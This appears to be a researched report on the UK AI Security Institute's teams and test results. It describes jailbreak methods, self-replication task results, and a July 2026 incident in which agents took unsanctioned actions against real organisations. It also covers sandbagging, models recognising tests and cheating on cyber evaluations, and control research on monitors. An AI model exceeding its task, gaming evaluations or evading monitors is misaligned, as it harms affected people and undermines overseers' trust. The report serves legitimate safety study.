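The Institute also made the comparison that had been missing in 2023. It asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher for those who used a frontier model than for those who had only the internet. Allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be between 2.8 and 7.9, which is still a clear advantage. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times higher would mean that about 54% of the AI group succeeded.

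Someone with a good protocol would still need materials and equipment to make a weapon, and these remain barriers. But the Institute also found in internal studies that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. These findings make the early decision to focus on biology look sound, since they concern the question on which experts had disagreed. In late 2025, models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but still struggled to put them together in the right order.

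Models' cyber capabilities have improved faster than the Institute expected. Its Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, the Institute had found that the doubling was getting faster and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trends. In 2025, models still struggled with simulated multi-stage attacks, but in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the Institute's multi-step simulations. The intelligence assessment's doubts about fully automated hacking by 2025 were therefore reasonable, but such doubts would be much harder to defend now.

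The evidence on autonomy has changed the most. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 tasks related to self-replication, such as obtaining computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computers than at copying themselves and staying in place. The tasks were also simpler than their real-world equivalents.

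For this worry to come true, an AI system would have to act against people's wishes as well as have the ability to do so. As of the end of 2025, no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the Institute's tests, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

That changed in July 2026, during one of the Institute's own cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The agents were supposed to be solving a cybersecurity challenge but went beyond it in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The attempts failed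 and caused no known harm, according to the Institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026).

The conditions made this behaviour more likely. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the Institute had switched off some of the models' safeguards and deliberately connected the agents to the internet, and that nobody had told them explicitly what they were not allowed to do there. The agents were also pursuing a task that people had given them, so the incident is not an example of AI seeking power for itself. It does show that capable agents can cross obvious boundaries without being told to, which was largely speculation in 2023. In September the Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Autonomy has turned out to be a good choice of research area, although it had the weakest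 case in 2023.

Safeguards have improved unevenly. By December 2025, the Institute had found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. But the effort required had risen sharply in some cases. An expert needed ten minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later. Protections against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break; the difficulty depended on how much work developers had put into defending them. This supports the decision to test safeguards separately from abilities.

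On societal impacts, the Trends Report also found that more than a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social contact, and that models were becoming more persuasive. Critics had accused the government of neglecting this kind of harm, which comes from ordinary use.

The clearest gap in the early list was crime and deception that did not involve hacking. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries, found increasing concern about biological weapons, cyber-attacks and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. In February 2024, the Institute had given the first two their own workstreams, but not deepfakes. By October 2024, it had added criminal misuse to its work on societal impacts. A year earlier, the government's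 assessment had placed fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images among the most likely harms.

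## In what order were the first five teams formed?

The Institute's first five research teams formed between November 2023 and June 2024. It never published the order, but adverts and reports from those months partly show it. The first functioning team was probably the one for chemical and biological work. Societal impacts was the first area with a publicly named leader, in January 2024. The cyber misuse and safeguards teams still had no leads on 5 February, and it is unclear whether the autonomous systems team had one. By April the Institute was testing models in four of the five areas, and a job advert on 24 June listed all five teams.

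### The search for team leads

In January 2024 the Institute (AISI) was looking for three people to build and lead research teams on cyber misuse evaluations, loss of control evaluations and safeguard analysis, according to its *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*. The list had no such post for chemical and biological work or for societal impacts.

The word "build" suggests that these three teams did not yet exist, although some of their work was already under way. Trail of Bits had begun testing models' cyber abilities for the Taskforce in July 2023, and METR and Apollo Research had worked on loss of control. The Institute now wanted permanent teams to take on work that contractors and partners had started.

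On 5 February Hogarth still listed the cyber and safeguards lead posts as vacant. He did not mention the loss-of-control post, so the Institute may have filled it by then. But he was only giving examples of open jobs, so he may have left it out.

In the same report, Hogarth gave the work on societal impacts to Summerfield, whose Oxford college had announced his appointment on 23 January. Four days after Hogarth's report, the AI Safety Institute wrote that Summerfield "will lead this workstream" before the next round of tests, with a staff of researchers, engineers and behavioural or social scientists. Because the statement is in the future tense, it is unclear how many of these staff had already joined.

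In the table, "stated" means a source gives the date, and "inferred" means the date comes from indirect evidence, such as the date another website copied an advert.

| Team | First named as a priority | Lead advertised or named | First results after the teams were planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Biology: 7 September 2023 (stated); chemistry: 2 November 2023 (stated) | Sophie Rose named after February 2025 (inferred) | 20 May 2024 (stated) |
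| Cyber misuse | 7 September 2023 (stated) | Advertised January 2024 (inferred); vacant on 5 February 2024 (stated) | 20 May 2024 (stated) |
| Autonomous systems | 2 November 2023, as "loss of control" (stated) | Advertised January 2024 (inferred); Alan Cooney named by early 2025 (inferred) | 20 May 2024 (stated) |
| Safeguards | 2 November 2023, as "system safety and security" (stated) | Advertised January 2024 (inferred); vacant on 5 February 2024 (stated) | 20 May 2024 (stated) |
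| Societal impacts | 2 November 2023 (stated) | Chris Summerfield named 23 January 2024 (stated) | Not among the May 2024 results |

The last column leaves out the results the Institute published on 9 February 2024. They covered all five subjects, but they came from research done before or during the Bletchley summit, when the Taskforce had no subject teams.

The lack of a January advert for a chemical and biological lead doesn't establish that the Institute already had one. It may have, but it may also have had no plans for the post yet, or have advertised it earlier or elsewhere. It could also have recruited someone by recommendation or on secondment, as the Taskforce often did. The Institute didn't advertise for a societal impacts lead either, and that post was filled, but this is clear only from Wadham College's announcement. No similar announcement exists for chemistry and biology.

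The list of adverts also shows only the posts open in January, so it would omit any post that the Institute advertised in December and filled by the new year. The government's own copy of AISI's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute* now contains only a link to the Institute's website, but the January text survives in copies that other sites made.

### When the chemical and biological team started work

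The work itself is better evidence of an early start. Before the summit, government researchers had run their own microbiology tests, while Trail of Bits did much of the work on cyber-attacks. By April 2024 the Institute had a private set of more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions. For its cyber tests that month, it had written only ten challenges and took the other 95 from public competitions. It had written two tasks for its tests of AI agents.

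The large stock of original questions suggests that the chemical and biological researchers had been working longer, or that there were more of them. Another possible explanation is that the Institute had little choice but to write the questions itself, because it wanted security-relevant science questions that no model could have seen in training. For hacking, universities already publish challenges for students.

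The team was almost certainly recruiting by May 2024. A copy of an AI Safety Institute advert for a chemical and biological researcher is dated 18 May, with no year, but the same job appeared on another site on 24 June 2024. The researcher would work on "narrow" AI tools, which are models built for one scientific purpose, such as designing proteins. A team hiring for a specialism like this probably already had people doing the more basic work.

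Nobody has publicly identified the person who led the team in 2024. In an undated advert from when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, AISI described the lead as an established biosecurity expert but gave no name. It first named a chemical and biological lead in an advert, Sophie Rose, after it had become the AI Security Institute.

Rose was not in charge when the Institute ran its April 2024 tests. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) lists her as a witness on 30 April, when she was a senior biosecurity policy adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. AISI's *Workstream Lead, Chem Bio*, an advert probably from July 2025, was for a job running a team of around 20 people, including machine learning engineers, biologists, chemists and government experts. Rose may have got that job. By then, this one team was nearly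 as large as the Institute's whole technical research staff had been in February 2024.

### What each team had to study

AISI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024), a 24 June advert for applicants with no team preference, lists the five teams' remits.

The chemical and biological team studied how AI was advancing abilities that could lead to harm. Its remit covered general language models and specialised scientific systems. It was to examine the help AI could give novices and possible future dangers, such as AI that could design biological agents. The AI Safety Institute's examples of daily work on specialised systems were designing a test for protein design tools, trying out a new biological model on different datasets, and explaining the lessons to policymakers.

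The cyber misuse team studied how AI might help criminals and whether existing cybersecurity measures could withstand AI systems. The second task was not in January's advert for a team lead, which was about measuring what models could do and how much they helped novices.

The safeguards team tested how well a model's protections withstood different kinds of attack. Its remit had hardly changed since January, when the Institute described the work as combining machine learning and security.

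Societal impacts had the loosest remit of the five teams. It covered any effect of advanced models that could have "widespread implications for our societal fabric". The examples given were damage to trust in information, psychological and cognitive wellbeing, and unequal outcomes. Researchers could measure some of these in experiments with volunteers, but a decline in public trust would take years to show and would have many causes besides AI.

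AISI kept this division into teams at least through the summer. In another advert, which closed on 28 August, it described the five remits in the same words. It asked candidates to choose a team but warned that their work would sometimes extend into other teams' remits.

### From loss of control to autonomous systems

The Institute renamed its fifth team while setting it up. In January it advertised for a "Loss of Control Evaluations Lead", but by 5 February it was calling the subject "autonomous systems".

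The subject matter changed less than the name. In November 2023, DSIT had planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves, adapt when people tried to intervene, or help create more powerful systems. In January the Institute narrowed this to two subjects for the new lead to start with: uncontrolled self-improvement and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and adjusts so that it can keep running.

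By June each of these had its own group inside the autonomous systems team. In an advert for that team, the AI Safety Institute described four sub-teams:

- **Auto-replication** studied the risk that an AI system could copy itself onto other hardware.
- **Self-improvement** studied the risk that models could keep making themselves more capable, quickly and without control.
- **Manipulation and deception** looked for ways to detect an AI system that was misleading the people overseeing it.
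- **Agents** built AI agents for the other researchers to test.

The first two match the January post almost exactly, which is strong evidence that the autonomous systems team grew out of it. Manipulation and deception had been in DSIT's plan but not in the January advert. The agents group was new and, unlike the others, did not study a risk of its own. Its goal was to build agents that beat the best publicly available ones, because if the Institute had tested models with poor tools, it could have mistaken a dangerous model for a harmless one.

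The new name was also broader than the old one. In June the team's work included cases in which an AI system pursued goals its designers had not intended, as well as chains of events that began with someone misusing a system, which "loss of control" describes less well.

Alan Cooney is the earliest known lead of this team. OECD's *Alan Cooney*, a conference speaker's profile, lists Cooney as "Head of Autonomous Systems" at the AI Safety Institute, so it probably dates from 2024, and from early 2025 at the latest. Before working in AI safety, Cooney was an investment consultant and founded a start-up, which another company bought in 2023. It is unclear whether Cooney got the job through the January advert or took over from someone else. Cooney's title later became "Head of Autonomous Systems & Control", according to AISI's *Alan Cooney*.

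### The platform team and Inspect

A sixth group, the platform team, supported the other five. In June the Institute listed it after the research teams but still referred to "five workstreams", presumably because the platform team didn't study a risk of its own.

The platform team may be older than most of the teams it served. In the January adverts, the Institute asked its future head of engineering to "lead our Platform Team", but asked the three research leads to build theirs. The word "our" suggests that some platform engineers were already in place, which would fit with the Taskforce's recruitment of software engineers in October 2023.

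The team ran the Institute's cloud computing, worked with the department's corporate services to get researchers suitable laptops and other devices, and took on much of the technical responsibility for security. In January the Institute also wanted software engineers to build interfaces for experts to use in red-teaming, set up fast and secure connections to AI models, and let the Institute host and retrain models itself. Without a shared team, each research group would have had to solve these problems separately.

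The platform team's best-known product is Inspect, a software library for running tests on language models. Researchers can use it to question a model, converse with it over several turns, give it tools, and have a second model grade the answers. In June 2024 all five research teams used it. A cyber researcher and a biologist could therefore write very different tests and run both on the same new model without connecting each test to the model separately.

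The Institute released Inspect publicly in spring 2024, but the exact date is uncertain. The Institute dates the announcement to 21 April in the list of posts on its website, while Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* (2024) puts the release in early May. Hogarth described the website as brand new on 20 May, so the Institute must have added the earlier posts afterwards, and the April date could be when someone wrote the announcement or first put the code online. Either way, the Institute used Inspect for its tests that April.

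According to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using Inspect by November 2024. The Institute released dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect that month. In June 2026 it released parts of the research software it had built around Inspect.

Publishing the software let outsiders check how the Institute ran its tests and improve the tools, but AI developers could also practise on any test the Institute released. The Institute kept its most sensitive questions private.

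### What the April 2024 tests found

In April 2024 the Institute tested five publicly available large language models. It published the results on 20 May in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. These results are the earliest public evidence of the teams at work. AISI (2024) credited the post to "technical staff" and did not say which team ran which test, but the four subjects tested correspond to four of the five teams.

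The cyber and safeguards lead posts were still vacant on 5 February. If candidates faced anything like the six hiring stages that the Institute later planned for researchers, the new leads would have had little time to design tests before April. Researchers in those two areas probably began without a permanent lead.

The Institute identified the models only by colour: Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It declined to tell the press which models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly. It did not run every test on every model.

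| Subject | Models tested | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 5 | More than 600 written questions | Most models did about as well as experts |
| Cyber | 5 | 105 hacking challenges | The best solved over half of those for school students |
| Agents | 3 | Software tasks of under an hour to about 20 hours | Two solved 20–40% of short tasks; none finished a long one |
| Safeguards | 4 | Public and private sets of harmful questions | With simple attacks, all complied with almost every request at least once in five tries |

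#### Chemistry and biology

The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology, such as programming laboratory robots. Some were written as if by a novice and contained a misconception that the model had to notice to answer well. Others were written as if by an expert with a very specialised problem. The models had to write their answers, so they could not score by guessing from a list.

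The Institute compared the models with experts who had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web, and had up to an hour for each question. Most models did about as well as the experts. The Yellow model gave incomplete answers more often than the experts, and the Green model was slightly weaker. The Purple model beat the experts at proposing experiments in advanced biology, but models sometimes invented function names when writing code for laboratory robots.

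For the human benchmark, only two experts answered the basic biology questions, three answered those in each of two other areas, and eleven shared the advanced biology questions. One unusually strong or weak expert could therefore have shifted the benchmark a good deal.

A language model graded the answers. It accepted an answer that human graders thought was wrong less than 1% of the time, but its grades often differed from theirs on which answers were partly right. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between the human graders themselves. On this measure, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The finding that models knew a lot of science is therefore more secure than the finding that Yellow's answers were often incomplete.

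These tests measured knowledge, but by then the Institute was also running uplift studies. The New York Times reported that by 2026 the Institute had got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

#### Cyber-attacks

The Institute's cyber tests used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system or file. Each model could run code and edit files. It had three attempts at each challenge, and the Institute counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

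The most capable models solved more than half of the 83 challenges for high school students. On the 12 for university students, they could sometimes work out how a program functioned but made no progress on other kinds of problem. Cryptography was the hardest subject overall.

Because models might have seen the public challenges and their solutions during training, the Institute also tested them on the ten it had written itself. Models did about as well on those, and the Institute took this as a sign that memorised answers had not inflated the scores. The evidence is weak, because with only ten challenges, one more success raises the score by ten percentage points.

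The Institute acknowledged that puzzles designed for teaching might not measure the most relevant skills, and it planned to move on to longer attacks in realistic settings. It reports that by 2026 the best models had completed a simulated attack of this kind from start to finish.

#### Agents

The agent tests measured whether a model could finish software tasks without human help. The Institute sorted the tasks by how long they would take an expert engineer, from less than an hour for a short task, such as fixing a fault on a Linux computer, to a long task, such as building a web application, that could take four to 20 hours.

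The Purple and Blue models completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. The Green model completed less than 10% of the short tasks, and the Institute did not try it on the others. On short tasks, models often failed because of small errors in their code. On long tasks, they made good plans but did not test their work properly or correct early mistakes, and they sometimes treated unfinished steps as finished.

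To show that poor tools were not to blame for the models' complete failure on the long tasks, the Institute tried its agent on the public GAIA test. The agent scored 25%, just ahead of a rival on 24% but well behind the leader on 32%. The agents sub-team had not yet reached its goal of beating every public system, so better tools might have raised the models' scores somewhat, but poor tools are unlikely to explain the complete failure.

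In 2024, people worried that agents might one day be hard to control. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack in the incident that July.

#### Safeguards

The safeguards researchers first asked four models openly harmful questions. Most models usually refused, but the Green model complied with up to 28% of the questions in the Institute's private set.

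The researchers then tried simple attacks. They put each question into a prepared template, or followed a few steps to write a prompt for it, using only the access available to an ordinary software developer. A basic attack might tell the model to begin its reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help". They developed one attack for each model on a small set of questions and tested it on different ones. Every model complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts.

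An attack that made a model talk nonsense would be less dangerous. To check for this, the researchers asked the model harmless questions on similar subjects with and without the attack, and found no substantial drop in accuracy. This evidence was indirect, because they did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

The Institute has since reported that some developers' protections are much harder to break. But in May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

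#### The missing subject

In May 2024, the Institute published no results on societal impacts, saying only that it was researching how AI systems directly affect the people who use them. Societal impacts was therefore the last of the five areas to report its own results, although it was the first with a publicly named leader.

One likely reason is that the research needed volunteers. In February the Institute had said it was still developing ethical oversight and data protection for studies of human participants. A cyber researcher could run a hacking challenge on a model overnight, but someone studying how a chatbot affects people's beliefs had to recruit participants and get approval first. The team may therefore have been working even though it had no results in May.

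### Sixteen models in the first year

Before the April exercise, the Institute had already tested an unnamed frontier model ahead of its release, as the Chancellor announced in that year's Budget. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME reported that the Institute had tested three models before their launch, and the other two, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, came out after the Budget. Two of TIME's sources said the Gemini Ultra test found no significant new risks.

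If that is right, some researchers at the Institute were testing an unreleased model at about the time the Institute was still advertising for people to lead its cyber and safeguards teams.

By 13 November 2024 the Institute had tested 16 models, Ilott and Leung wrote. They did not list them or say how many had gone through the tests in all five areas. The April exercise can account for at most five, so the Institute must have tested at least 11 others during the year. (Its own count of the April models is inconsistent: in October 2024 the AI Safety Institute wrote that it had published results for four, which is the number in the safeguards tests.)

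The Institute could not test every model that companies released. In February it said that it chose models by their likely danger, which it estimated from the computing power used to train them and from how widely people would be able to use them. By October it was also trying out three levels of testing, so that it could examine more models without giving each one the same attention:

| Level | Method | Time for the tests |
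|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days |
| Standard | Some work by hand, including new attacks on safeguards | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of human users | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result at one level would lead to tests at the next. The Institute described this as the system it was working towards, so it probably did not test all 16 models this way. The approach also depends on the quick, automated tests revealing problems. If researchers do not find the right way to prompt a model, it may look harmless in these tests, and nobody may examine it more closely.

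## Which teams came later, and why?

After June 2024 the Institute began looking for ways to make models safer, as well as testing them. Its May 2025 *Our Research Agenda* listed 11 research areas, compared with five teams a year earlier. Six covered particular risks, two how to test models well, and three protections. By 2026 the Institute had regrouped four of the first five teams, mostly without publishing a reason.

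Some of the new work consisted of grants to outside researchers. In the table, "inferred" dates come from job adverts and other indirect evidence.

| Work | What it was | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Team, later split up | Between April and August 2024 (inferred) |
| Systemic AI safety | Grants programme | Announced 22 May 2024 (stated) |
| Science of evaluations | Team | Between June 2024 and May 2025 (inferred) |
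| Criminal misuse | Team | 14 February 2025 (stated) |
| Control | Team | By 11 March 2025 (inferred) |
| Alignment | Team | By 11 March 2025 (inferred) |
| Human influence | Team | By 6 May 2025 (inferred) |
| Societal resilience | In-house research | 2025 (stated) |
| Alignment Project | Grants programme | 2025 (stated) |
| Red Team | Group of three sub-teams | Between June 2025 and May 2026 (inferred) |
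| Risk models for AI agents | Team | Early 2026 (inferred) |
| Model transparency | Team | By about May 2026 (inferred) |

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The AI Security Institute divides it into three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects them.

AISI sketched a case that an AI company could make for using an agent that can see sensitive information. The company claims that the agent will not leak the information, and its evidence is that a red team tried to make a model leak data and failed. AISI identified three further things the company would have to show, because the red team's failure proves little if any of them is false. The red team must have brought out the model's full ability to steal data, the protections must work at least as well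 in real use as they did in the test, and the company must have been cautious when it used the results to estimate the risk.

When Irving arrived in April 2024, other people were already running evaluations. Those tests are enough if they show that a model is unable to cause a disaster, but once a model has dangerous abilities, someone has to explain why it is still safe. Safety cases were meant to address this later problem. In August 2024 AISI argued that tests showing inability still sufficed for the most severe risks, such as permanent loss of human control, but that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. The Institute also had a practical reason to prepare, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included safety cases in their plans for more capable models.

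Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that the Institute started a "Safety Case Team" shortly after he joined. The team was not among the five in the June 2024 job advert, so it was probably very small or did not exist yet. In August AISI still described its safety case work as a series of projects and collaborations, and was hiring research scientists for it. Its partners included two unnamed AI companies, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, the last two of which had also been partners of the Taskforce.

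AISI admitted that nobody could yet write a full safety case for a model far more advanced than those of 2024. It planned instead to write "sketches" of the argument and evidence a company might one day need. It did not expect the first sketches to justify much confidence. One argument against starting so early was that AI progress might stall before the worst risks became possible. AISI replied that it should prepare for both outcomes, which looks sensible given how models have progressed since.

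### Societal resilience

The programme Hogarth announced just before the Seoul summit in May 2024 turned out to be a grants programme. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, Donelan offered researchers up to £8.5 million to study how to protect society from AI risks. Summerfield was to lead it with Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher joining on secondment.

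The official reason matched Hogarth's point that many risks come from how people deploy a model. In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the Institute acknowledged that it had so far concentrated on the models themselves and said it wanted to study the systems and infrastructure around them. One suggested project was to slow the spread of fake images by changing the platforms that carry them. The Institute had dropped disinformation from its own list of tests three months earlier, so the grants brought the subject back for outside researchers to study.

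Applications opened on 15 October, nearly five months after the announcement and after a change of government. By then AISI was also giving a more urgent reason, that many more sectors might adopt AI within two to five years. The first phase was worth £4 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. That was enough for 20 grants at the £200,000 maximum.

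The Institute's in-house research on societal resilience came later. In May 2025 AISI called it "a new research activity for 2025", but did not say whether it had its own team. Its purpose was to find out how people and organisations were using AI, particularly in sectors where the public could not easily avoid it, and to help the government prepare for large-scale harm. One risk AISI listed was that people would rely on AI too much, which resembles the gradual handover of decisions that the Institute's model tests could not detect.

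### Checking the tests

The Institute's early tests had some weaknesses. In April 2024, for example, only two experts had set the human benchmark for basic biology. In an undated job advert, AISI described a Science of Evaluations team that would be "an independent voice on the quality of our testing reports". The team would also try to predict what a new model could do before anyone tested it.

The advert offered the chance to be an "early hire", so the team was new. It probably formed in the second half of 2024, because it was missing from the June list of teams, and Ilott and Leung wrote in November that AISI had recently invited outsiders to collaborate on the science of evaluations. The following May, AISI explained that it formed the team because testers across the field still disagreed about methods and terms, had immature tools, and often analysed their data haphazardly.

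A team inside the Institute can catch a weak benchmark or an overconfident conclusion before ministers and AI companies act on it, though the team cannot be fully independent.

By May 2025 the Institute had also created a research area called "capabilities post-training", for getting the best possible performance out of a model. It probably grew out of the agents sub-team within autonomous systems, which had done similar work in 2024. AISI did not explain the change, but the cyber and science researchers also needed strong agents, so it made sense to build the agents centrally.

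### The new name and the criminal misuse team

When Kyle renamed the Institute on 14 February 2025, he created one new team and announced no closures. The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Its purpose is to find out how much AI helps criminals beyond what they could already do with the internet, and to help developers and the police respond. The UK government named AI-made images of child sexual abuse as an early concern.

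The official reason for creating the criminal misuse team was the one Kyle gave for renaming the institute, a focus on serious security risks. The societal impacts work had already covered criminal misuse, but the subject now had its own team and a formal link with the Home Office.

Kyle also promised that the Institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. This was accurate for most of the teams. The main exception was bias, which Kyle ruled out. He told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other DSIT programmes were dealing with it, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination.

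The Institute kept working on loss of control under its new name, although the subject is more closely associated with "safety" than "security". In the same letter, Kyle wrote that the country could not afford to ignore risks from the models themselves. About two weeks later, the Institute was publicly recruiting for two teams that worked on those risks.

### Control and alignment

The alignment team looks for ways to stop an AI system from trying to cause harm, and the control team looks for ways to prevent the harm if the system tries anyway. Together with the safeguards team, which deals with human misuse, they made up what the Institute called its Solutions Group.

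AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from 11 March 2025, gives the reason. After a year of building tests, the Institute believed that models' abilities were advancing faster than the protections against them, and that the gap was "growing fast". It said it needed both teams because control methods might stop working once models became too capable for people to check what they were doing, so later systems would also require alignment research.

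The alignment team was the newer part of this effort. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), a member of the team, called it "a new team" and said it used safety cases to break a broad claim of safety into smaller problems that researchers could work on in parallel. Pfau said it also planned to fund outside research. The team was advertising for a manager in June 2025, and AISI's *Research Manager* named Irving as the leader of its research.

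In his insider's account, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that the Institute split the Safety Case Team into several teams because different risks called for different work. He does not name them all, but control and alignment are the most likely successors, since both teams wrote safety case sketches and neither was on the list in June 2024.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving orders the risks by how close they are. Companies largely agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have defences in place, so the Institute can concentrate on breaking them. Experts disagree much more about loss of control. When the Institute began its research on AI control, no developer had defences against loss of control, so researchers had to simulate defences to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring defences of this kind. Irving calls alignment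 "subtler still".

Irving was about to start an alignment organisation when he wrote this, so he was not neutral about alignment's importance. But his account fits the dates of the adverts and explains why one small team became several. He also says such research is worth doing outside AI companies because their safety teams tend to pursue a narrow range of approaches, which may not be enough.

The Institute's alignment team also ran the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the government's stated reasons for the fund were that alignment was one of the most urgent technical problems of the time and that solving it would remove a major barrier to AI adoption. The fund grew as companies, charities and other governments joined, and it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round,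 according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. That is an average of roughly £450,000 per project, more than twice the largest grant available for systemic safety. The Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

By then the team was losing people. Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts left to found a non-profit with researchers from Timaeus, which studies the theory of alignment. *Import AI 461* reported the launch on 15 June (Clark, 2026). The non-profit, first called Sequent and now Resolution, hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, while the Institute's 2024 target for its entire technical research staff was 50 to 60. More members of the alignment team joined the founders, and it is unclear how many stayed. In late 2026 AISI still listed alignment among its research areas.

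### What became of the first five teams

#### Cyber misuse and autonomous systems

By early 2026 the Institute wanted one person to lead its work on both cyber and autonomous systems. AISI's *Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems*, a job advert probably from February, describes a technical lead for several teams in "Research Unit 2". These teams worked on cyber offence, cyber defence, autonomous agents and other systems that use tools, and they remained separate under the shared lead.

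AISI gave no reason for the grouping in the advert. The most likely reason is that the two subjects had become hard to separate. In May 2025 the autonomous systems team was already planning to work with the cyber team on whether an AI system could break into a developer's network and steal a model's weights, a risk relevant to both teams.

Alan Cooney had previously led autonomy together with control. The Institute did not explain that combination either, and it is unclear when it began.

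#### Safeguards

In June 2025 safeguards was still a separate team in the Solutions Group. Xander Davies led it, as he told an audience of researchers in *Safeguards in 2025+*. By about May 2026 the team had become part of a larger Red Team, with sub-teams for misuse, control and alignment. The alignment sub-team was probably recruiting by March, through an advert titled *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

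The Institute files a February 2025 blog post on safeguards under "Red Team", but the safeguards team was still separate four months later. The Institute must have added the label afterwards, so the blog's labels cannot narrow down the date.

The Institute published no explanation for bringing the sub-teams together, though *Expression of Interest*, an advert for the Red Team, said that they shared methods, tools and findings. Irving's account suggests they were brought together because, once AI companies had real systems for monitoring their agents, control researchers could attack those systems much as safeguards researchers attacked filters. The Institute wrote that the control sub-team "grew out of our previous work on control", and in July 2026 it published early lessons from testing the companies' monitors.

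The alignment sub-team looks for signs that existing models are misaligned, while the alignment team that Irving led worked on ways to make future models trustworthy. Davies continued to lead the misuse work, now jointly with Eric Winsor, according to AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert that closed in September 2026.

#### Societal impacts

By May 2025 the Institute had divided most of this team's subjects among its human influence, societal resilience and criminal misuse teams. It did not announce a split, and only the criminal misuse team has a stated start date.

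The human influence team studies how AI changes people's attitudes and behaviour, including through persuasion, bad advice and emotional attachment to chatbots. AISI said it formed the team because people were handing more decisions to AI, which might then manipulate them or steer them without their noticing. AISI feared this could destabilise society if it happened at a large enough scale.

This was another change of category for persuasion, which had already moved from misuse to autonomous systems. The categories still overlap, because in late 2026 AISI also included the manipulation of humans in its description of autonomy research.

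In early 2026, the Institute's advert for a head of cyber and autonomy still mentioned "societal impacts" as an area with its own lead. The Institute may have kept the name as a heading for several of the newer teams.

#### Chemical and biological risks

This team is the only one of the five known to have continued without merging or splitting. In May 2025 the Institute called the team's subject "dual-use science" and withheld all details of the work, but in 2026 it was recruiting for a "Chem Bio" team. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for that team, online in November 2026, described work on models' dangerous abilities and on safeguards against them. The safeguards work overlaps with the Red Team's.

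The Institute has not explained why it kept the chemical and biological team separate, but secrecy is the most plausible reason. Everyone appointed to the team in late 2026 needed the highest level of security clearance. The Red Team's misuse sub-team normally required at least a criminal record check and the government's baseline check. If the Institute had merged the two, it would have had to vet many more people or keep some of them away from their colleagues' work. In 2026, the chemical and biological team was also building its own engineering group, with posts open only to British nationals.

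### The newest teams

The model transparency team exists because testers may no longer be able to trust a model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, hide what it can do or give a misleading account of its reasoning. In adverts from about May 2026, AISI said such behaviour would undermine the safety claims that governments and developers rely on. Joseph Bloom leads the team, which tries to keep tests and monitoring reliable as models become harder to understand.

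This worry dates back to at least May 2025, when the autonomous systems team was studying "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The evidence for it grew in 2026. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the organisation's name and inferred who one of its human operators was. In July, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

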